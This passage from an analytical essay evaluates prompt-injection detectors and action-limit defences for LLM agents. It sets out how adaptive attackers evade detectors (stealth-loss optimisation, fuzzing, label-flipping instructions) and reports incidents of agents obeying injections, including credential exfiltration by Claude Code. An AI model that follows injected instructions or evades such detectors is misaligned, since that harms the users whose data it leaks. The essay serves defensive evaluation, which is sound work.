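PIShield is a probe, like the detectors in Fomin's study. Its linear classifier takes as input the activations of an unmodified language model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by default) at the last token of the suspect text. Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 20,000 texts, half of them with everyday instructions inserted, and chose the model layer that gave the best accuracy on held-out data.

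This design assumes that a model trained to follow instructions must represent somewhere whether a text contains an instruction. Zou and colleagues found some support for this. Several instruction-trained models had layers that separated clean and attacked texts well, while a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training had no such layers. On static tests, PIShield missed 1.4% of injections on average, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It took about 33 milliseconds per text, compared with 753 for DataSentinel.

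The adaptive attacker had full access to the target model, the detection model and the linear classifier. If *h*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to an injection, the attacker's two losses were

stealth loss = −ln(1 − *h*(*x*)),

effect loss = how far the target model's output is from the response the attacker wants,

and the attack minimised

stealth loss + λ · effect loss, with λ = 1.

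The stealth loss is 4.6 when the detector's score *h* is 0.99. PIShield's threshold is 0.5, so a text passes once its stealth loss falls below 0.69. Zou and colleagues ran a gradient attack for 100 steps on 100 texts from each of four benchmarks. PIShield missed about 2 of the 400 texts, all from one benchmark.

### Does a more effective injection become easier to detect?

Zou and colleagues suggest that evading PIShield and making the target model obey may be inherently contradictory goals. The model has to register the injected text as an instruction in order to obey it, and PIShield is designed to detect that internal signal. If they are right, an attacker can't overcome this conflict by searching longer. A detector that relies on wording wouldn't have this advantage, because an attacker can change the wording without weakening the instruction.

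The experiment is weak evidence for this argument, because the optimisation may have failed for other reasons, such as the fixed weight λ on the effect loss. Suppose a change in wording lowered the stealth loss from 4.6 to 0.6 but raised the effect loss from 1 to 6 (invented numbers). With λ = 1, the total would rise from 5.6 to 6.6, and the attack would reject a change that evades the detector. With λ = 0.5, the total would fall from 5.1 to 3.6, and the attack could accept the change and try to recover the lost effect later. Zou and colleagues report the adaptive attack at only one value of λ.

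They also report miss rates without saying how often the optimised texts worked on the target model. If the goals conflict, making an attack stealthier should make it less effective, and testing this requires measuring both. Setting λ to zero would be a useful check, because an attacker who ignores effectiveness should be able to evade the detector easily. If the attack still failed to evade it, the optimiser would be at fault.

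The optimiser may well have been too weak, since gradient attacks on language models are unreliable. According to Nasr and colleagues, the standard version takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. The attack on PIShield used a fifth as many steps.

Wen and colleagues used a string to hide injections from their own probe, which is similar to PIShield, and the model still followed the injections. The two probes use different models and were trained on different texts, so PIShield might be harder to evade.

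The argument is even weaker when the target is a closed model. PIShield can't read that model's activations, so it has to use a separate open model as the detector. An injection would then have to register as an instruction in the target but not in the detector, which seems easier than doing both in the same model.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports strong protection in tests that included adaptive attackers who could see its detector's scores. The detector uses one probe to predict whether a text contains an injection and another to predict whether the target model will follow it, and blocks the text only if both results are positive. The researchers found that the two predictions can draw on different signals in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier token receives. If so, an attacker could make the model more likely to follow an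 injection without making the injection easier to detect.

Researchers outside the PIShield team have tested it on static attacks and got much worse results than the team did. It caught only 13.4% of the conditional injections in Szczepaniak and colleagues' documents. These injections are instructions too, so PIShield's signal evidently responds more strongly to some instructions than to others.

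### PromptArmor and a search that found little

PromptArmor uses an off-the-shelf language model to check a text for injections and quote any it finds. PromptArmor then deletes the quoted passages and passes the rest to the agent. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, Shi and colleagues measured a miss rate of 0.13% and a false positive rate of 0.56% on AgentDojo, and none of the attacks succeeded.

For the adaptive test, the team used a fuzzer, a program that generates many variations of an input and keeps the ones that work best. The fuzzer received each attack template's success rate and the range of tasks on which the template had worked. The team ran the fuzzer once against agents without a defence and once against agents with PromptArmor, and kept the five most successful templates from each run. An attack on a task counted as a success if any of the five worked.

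| | Templates found without PromptArmor | Templates found against PromptArmor |
|---|---:|---:|
| ASR, no defence | 70.48% | 36.99% |
| ASR, with PromptArmor | 0.00% | 0.34% |
| Injections PromptArmor missed | 4.86% | 2.26% |

PromptArmor did very well, but the fuzzer seems to have adapted little to it. Templates developed against PromptArmor evaded it less often than templates developed without it, whereas successful adaptation should have made them evade it more often. They were also only about half as effective as the other templates on undefended agents. This could reflect the conflict between stealth and effect that Zou and colleagues describe. A simpler explanation is that nearly every attempt failed, so the success rates gave the fuzzer very little information for improving the templates.

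Shi and colleagues left out attacks that require full access to the model because most agents use closed models. That is a reasonable basis for leaving out gradient attacks, but the strongest attacks on the filter models did not use gradients.

The team ran the adaptive test only with GPT-4.1, so the result also can't be assumed to carry over to small detectors. On the static attacks, Qwen3-8B missed 26.59% of injections without reasoning and 15.78% with it. Qwen3-0.6B wrongly flagged 62.57% of clean texts without reasoning and missed 75.71% of injections with it. PromptArmor's performance therefore depends heavily on the model behind it. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, PromptArmor missed 45.9% of injections on average.

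### Talking PromptShield out of its verdict

PromptShield outputs one of two labels, and an injection might cause it to output the harmless one. Jacob and colleagues tested this with two hand-written instructions addressed to the detector, using 200 injections based on its training data. One instruction never worked, and the other changed the label 11.4% of the time.

This is the weakest of the four tests. The team wrote the instructions with the detector in mind but did not revise them after seeing the results. The two instructions differed only in the answer they requested, yet one never succeeded and the other succeeded 11.4% of the time, so a third wording could plausibly do better. The texts also resembled the training data, which should have made them easier to recognise. On the other hand, an attack only had to evade the detector to count as a success.

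Jacob and colleagues list optimised attacks as a limitation of PromptShield and expect that it may perform worse as attackers change their methods.

### How strong were the tests?

The table compares the adaptive tests that the four teams ran on their own detectors.

| | DataSentinel | PIShield | PromptArmor | PromptShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection model | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned Llama |
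| Attacker's access | Everything except the key | Everything | Results of attacks | Knowledge of the answer format |
| Feedback | Gradients | Gradients | Success rates | None |
| Budget | 50 steps per text | 100 steps per text | One fuzzing run, best five templates | Two attempts |
| Variety of attack | One optimised attack, two hand-written | One optimised attack | One search method | One idea in two wordings |
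| Missed | 0–6%, or 87% if the tasks match | 0–2% | 2.26% | 0% and 11.4% |
| Adaptive attack by outsiders | Succeeded | None known | None known | None known |

DataSentinel and PIShield were both tested against attackers with far more access than a criminal would normally have. But access only helps an attacker who also has a good search method. DataSentinel withstood a gradient attack with nearly full knowledge of the system, then failed against an attacker that learned from scores. PIShield has so far been tested only against the kind of attack that DataSentinel withstood.

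Low miss rates in a team's own tests have not reliably predicted what outside testers find. Nasr and colleagues fully or substantially broke all twelve defences they studied, although attack success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of them. They argue that an experiment can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, so how much a failed attack shows depends on the effort behind it. A detector's developers have less reason than outsiders to keep trying after their attack fails.

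Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) also report, in *PISmith*, that leading defences against prompt injection remain vulnerable to an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. Such results are hard to compare, though, and Kurakin and colleagues found that few earlier adaptive attacks had an implementation others could reproduce.

The most favourable outside result is for PIGuard, an encoder classifier well below the 0.8-to-8-billion-parameter range. *CausalArmor* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested PIGuard against an attacker who could read the conversation between a user and an agent and plant injections tailored to it. With an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro, PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 88.87% to 5.57%, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 73.57% to 55.13%.

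The attacker that *CausalArmor* calls adaptive adjusts to the conversation, not to the detector. Nasr and colleagues' search adapted to PIGuard itself and succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

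## What is an evadable detector good for, and how should it be tested?

An attacker with 64 attempts usually gets past BrowseSafe-Guard, but many injections on the web are fixed texts that nobody has adapted to a particular product. A small detector can stop a lot of these. How much protection it adds depends on how often the agent would have followed the injections without it, and on how much damage the agent can do when the detector misses one.

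### What a cheap filter adds

Screening a million pages costs about $180 with BrowseSafe-Guard and roughly $19,000 to $181,000 with the frontier models that Chen and colleagues tested as detectors. The $180 pays for time on a rented graphics processor, so a company whose processor sits idle for part of the day would pay more per page. BrowseSafe-Guard scores a Markdown page in 81 milliseconds and an HTML page in 213 milliseconds.

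A developer can also use both a small detector and a frontier model, as Indeed does in RAPIDS. If nearly all of a million HTML pages are harmless, BrowseSafe-Guard will flag about 13,500 of them. Sending only those to a frontier model costs between $256 and $2,438, which brings the total to between $436 and $2,618. The frontier model can clear some of the false alarms, but it never receives an injection that the small detector missed.

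When a detector is inexpensive to run, it is also practical to check each page in several forms. GPT-OSS 20B, one of the prompted models, caught 73.70% of attacks with its best single text form and 87.68% when a flag in any of the three forms counted. But false alarms would also add up across forms, and Chen and colleagues do not report a combined false-positive rate (FPR).

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives another reason to check text before the agent reads it. Once an injection has made an agent send data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful, authorised request, so there may be no sign of the attack to find. Anthropic's coding and desktop agents can inspect a tool's output before it reaches the model, and the company says a small, fast classifier can do the inspection.

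### Catching the injections that work

Recall counts every injection equally, including the many that would have had no effect. A more useful number for a developer is how many of the injections that would have worked a detector stops.

The LLMail-Inject competition put attackers in a position where they had to satisfy both conditions. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it call a tool without the user's authorisation. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists the defences they faced:

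- Prompt Shields, Microsoft's text classifier, which is unrelated to the PromptShield detector
- TaskTracker, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations
- a language model acting as a judge
- Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart
- all of these together

Each combination of scenario, defence and target model (Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini) was a separate level. Teams competed for $10,000 and earned bonus points for solving levels that few others solved. The 839 participants made 208,095 distinct submissions, an average of about 248 each, which is far more tries than a static test allows.

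In a competition like this, a detector's recall can be much higher over all submissions than over the ones that would trigger the tool call. Suppose 300 of 10,000 submissions would trigger it (invented numbers). A detector that flags 9,000 of the 10,000 has 90% recall overall, but if it flags only 150 of the 300, it stops only half of the attacks that would have worked.

BrowseSafe-Guard's results on unmodified injections may show the same effect. It blocked 94.53% of the attacked pages, but successful attacks fell by only about two-thirds, from 41 to 14 of 1,024 tasks. If it had blocked working and non-working injections equally often, about two successful attacks would have remained. However, some of the 14 may have succeeded because blocking the page disrupted the user's task.

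### Recognising an injection and resisting it

A separate detector may still be useful when a frontier model can recognise injections, because the model may follow them anyway. In 74% of the cases where one of the fifteen models tested by Chen and colleagues followed an injection (8,182 of 11,035), the same model had flagged the page in a separate test.

The fifteen models flagged about 78% of all attacked pages on average, calculated from their published accuracy on Markdown, so the 74% figure is close to what one would expect if flagging an injection and following it were unrelated.

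Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same recall as detectors, each flagging 97% to 98% of the attacked Markdown pages. But Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, ten times as often as GPT-5.5 (1.97%).

The experiment defined following loosely, with GPT-5.4 as the judge counting any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change of tone or format. The agents also had instructions to carry out every step without pausing for confirmation, which probably made them more compliant. In a different set-up, Chen and colleagues counted only attacks that reached their goal, and the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 2.05% of tasks.

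A developer could ask the target model to classify every page before acting on it. This would use the model's own ability to detect injections, but the developer would pay the frontier model's price for each check and have to deal with its false alarms. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages.

### An output check that leaked nothing

The case against relying on detection starts with results over hundreds of attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations, one with no defence, using more than 20,000 attacks. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off and three secrets in its system prompt. A second copy of Gemini wrote ten attacks per round, received the replies and built on the most successful attacks.

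One of the defences was a large detector that combined a list of suspicious patterns with another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which screened each message. It failed in round 39, sooner than any other defence in the long test. Written security rules in the system prompt lasted 49 rounds. The longest-lasting defence of this kind repeated the rules before and after the user's message and lasted 277 rounds.

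Only the configurations with an output check leaked nothing. This check is ordinary application code that compares each reply with a short list of known strings from the system prompt and blocks the reply if it contains one, so it doesn't matter how the attacker persuaded the model. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 that they describe would total 30,000.

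The result covers only direct injections, in a setting where the developer knew in advance exactly which strings had to stay private. No such list exists for an agent that might forward the wrong email or buy the wrong product.

The scoring also favoured the output check. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if the reply contained, word for word, a secret, the assistant's name or a long phrase from the prompt, and the check looked for the same kind of match. A reply that revealed a secret in encoded or reworded form would have passed the check and would not have been counted as a leak. The team acknowledges this gap. Several of its members work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

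The study also found that layers that each failed alone did much better together on this task. With every layer except the output check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a complete secret. The worst scored 0.1 on a scale where each secret was worth 0.3. However, combinations of detectors did not stop the attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran on agents.

### Limits on what an agent may do

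A developer can also restrict the agent's actions, whatever text it reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls such defences system-level, to distinguish them from retraining the model or filtering its input. CaMeL, for example, divides the work between two language models. The planning model turns the user's request into a program that fixes which tools to use and in what order. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs, but it can't change the program.

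The difference from a detector is easy to write down. Let *q* be the user's request and *x* the untrusted text:

detector: the agent reads *x* only if *s*(*x*) < τ;

action limit: the agent may take action *a* only if *a* is in A(*q*).

A(*q*) is the set of actions that the request justifies. Since *x* does not appear in the second rule, no rewording of *x* can add an action to the set. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, A(*q*) includes reading mail but not sending it, and an email that tells the assistant to forward a private message does not change that.

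The stranger's request for rhyme would still work, because the quarantined model could write its summary in verse. Limits on actions don't prevent a misleading or altered answer. They are also hard to set when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. For example, the instruction "Add any meeting requests to my calendar" lets every sender put something in the calendar.

### Does an adaptive attack beat action limits?

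Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers of action limits have tested them mostly on fixed attacks, as developers of detectors once did. They therefore attacked Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted calls. An attacker can target this list because, by default, a language model can update it during the task after reading tool results, so *x* can influence A after all.

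The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, working on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments. The adaptive attack presented the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already approved, to try to get the updating model to permit it. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Environment | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent, fixed attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent, fixed attack |
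|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent did best in banking, where successful attacks fell by 90% and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In the workspace environment, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, but the agent completed only half as many tasks with it. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

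The adaptive attack was weak because it used one hand-written template that the team did not revise after seeing the results, much like PromptShield's test of its own detector. It did worse than the fixed attack, and Narisetty and colleagues think its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. They work for LaunchSafe, which bases its security tools on this approach, but they call the result one small data point. An attacker who used only permitted actions might do much better.

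*INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable benefit from such limits in a different setting, where agents run commands in a shell, a text interface to the whole computer. It tested Progent and a simplified defence based on CaMeL's main principle. In nine of ten comparisons, the confidence interval for the attack success rate overlapped that of the undefended agent. This may be because one shell command can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a rule that permits useful commands and blocks harmful ones. Both defences were adapted for the shell, so the result doesn't show that the full systems fail elsewhere.

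Anthropic has had a similar problem with a rule that was too broad. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could connect only to approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to Anthropic's address using the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests with the session's own credentials. Action limits can have bugs like any other software, but a developer who finds one can often fix it with a precise rule, whereas a detector retrained on one evasion may still miss the next attack if it is worded differently.

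Anthropic also describes an attack that a detector would have had little chance of catching. In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had pasted it in, it looked like the user's own request. Blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the attack.

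Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker limit. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

### One attempt and many

Models have become much better at resisting injection, which leaves less for a detector to catch. But attacks on them also succeed more often with repeated attempts. Anthropic reports success rates for single and repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Schneier (2026) gives figures for newer models in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's documentation.

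| Target | ASR, one attempt | ASR, repeated attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. With the same number of attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 ranged from 78.6% on a graphical interface to zero in a restricted coding environment. Across the rows, the success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the rate for a persistent attacker. For GPT-5.6 Sol, if each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

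Safeguards around the model can still help considerably. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an attacker that combined known techniques, and improved safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. That rate is a share of attacks, so if the attacker used all 100 attempts allowed per environment, it succeeded an average of 1.4 times in each. The test doesn't show how much any one safeguard contributed to the improvement.

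Even a long run of failed attacks does not rule out a later success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 3/*n*. So 6,000 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of 0.05%, which would give an attacker a 50% chance of at least one success in about 1,400 tries. This calculation assumes that the next attacker is no better than the earlier ones. Willison (2026), discussing a case with 6,000 failures, advises against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

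I think the same limit should apply to detectors. A detector is worth its small overhead when a miss means a bad summary or a change that the user can undo. If a miss could empty a bank account, something other than the detector has to prevent the transfer.

### What a published score should include

The failures of earlier tests suggest that developers should ask for the FPR alongside recall, and for the number of harmless texts used to measure it. By the 3/*n* rule, a claim that the FPR is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 harmless texts without a single false alarm, and WebAgentGuard's zero false alarms on 500 pages are compatible with a rate as high as 0.6%. Because injections are rare in real traffic, differences this small determine whether most alarms are false.

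A detector should be tested on at least one data source that was left out of training entirely. Randomly splitting texts from the same sources into training and test sets hides how much the detector has learned about the sources themselves. A similar test is to train the detector on older attacks and test it on newer ones.

For adaptive attacks, a single ASR should give way to a curve:

ASR(*k*) = share of tasks on which at least one of the first *k* attempts reaches the attacker's goal.

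Plotting the same curve without the detector shows how much the detector contributes at each budget. The curve should extend well beyond the first few attempts. In Deep and colleagues' study, the defence that repeated its rules had a worst leak score of 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277. They warn against tests shorter than 50 to 100 rounds, but two of their defences lasted more than 200 rounds before failing, so even a 100-round test would have missed those failures.

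The curve means little unless the report also states which model wrote the attacks, whether the attacker knew about the detector, and whether the attacker had access to the detector's parameters, scores or decisions. An attack should count as successful only if the target model carried out the attacker's goal, and evasion of the detector should be reported separately. Narisetty and colleagues' protocol also measures the effect on users: how many harmless tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval and how much extra computation it needs.

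Finally, someone other than the developers should repeat the attack. DataSentinel passed a demanding test by its own team but failed when outsiders attacked it, and nothing in the first test would have predicted that failure.

### BrowseSafe-Guard against this standard

BrowseSafe-Guard is a good detector to check because Chen and colleagues published more than most teams do.

| What to report | BrowseSafe-Guard |
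|---|---|
| Recall at a stated FPR | HTML: ≈97.2% at 0.83%; Markdown: ≈83.5% at 0.88% |
| Whole sources held out | No held-out websites or dates described |
| ASR by number of attempts | 1.37% at 1, 60.35% at 8, 69.63% at 16, 84.18% at 64 |
| Attacker's access | Agent's behaviour; access to the detector's decisions not stated |
| End-to-end success | Yes, with and without the detector |
| Harmless tasks completed | 91.21%, against 97.85% without the detector |
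| Independent retest | None known |

It does well on end-to-end success and burden on the user. The attempt curve is unusually informative because it shows that the attack success rate was still rising when the search stopped.

However, the static F1 of 98.29% comes from HTML, while the adaptive test used Markdown. Nobody has published an attack success rate for the detector on HTML, or at the stricter threshold that brings the Markdown false positive rate below 1%. That threshold lets more injections through, so the 84.18% attack success rate is probably too low for a version that users would tolerate.

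Chen and colleagues could fill the gap in the second row with data they already have. Their dated collection contains 30,552 distinct, consistently labeled injections from live websites. Training on those seen before July 2026 would leave 3,761 newer ones for testing. The test would not be very hard, because the last quarter added only 19 new combinations of attack type, placement and goal to the 595 already seen, and the same two filters had selected all the pages. Injections that another company collected from a different agent's traffic would be a better test.
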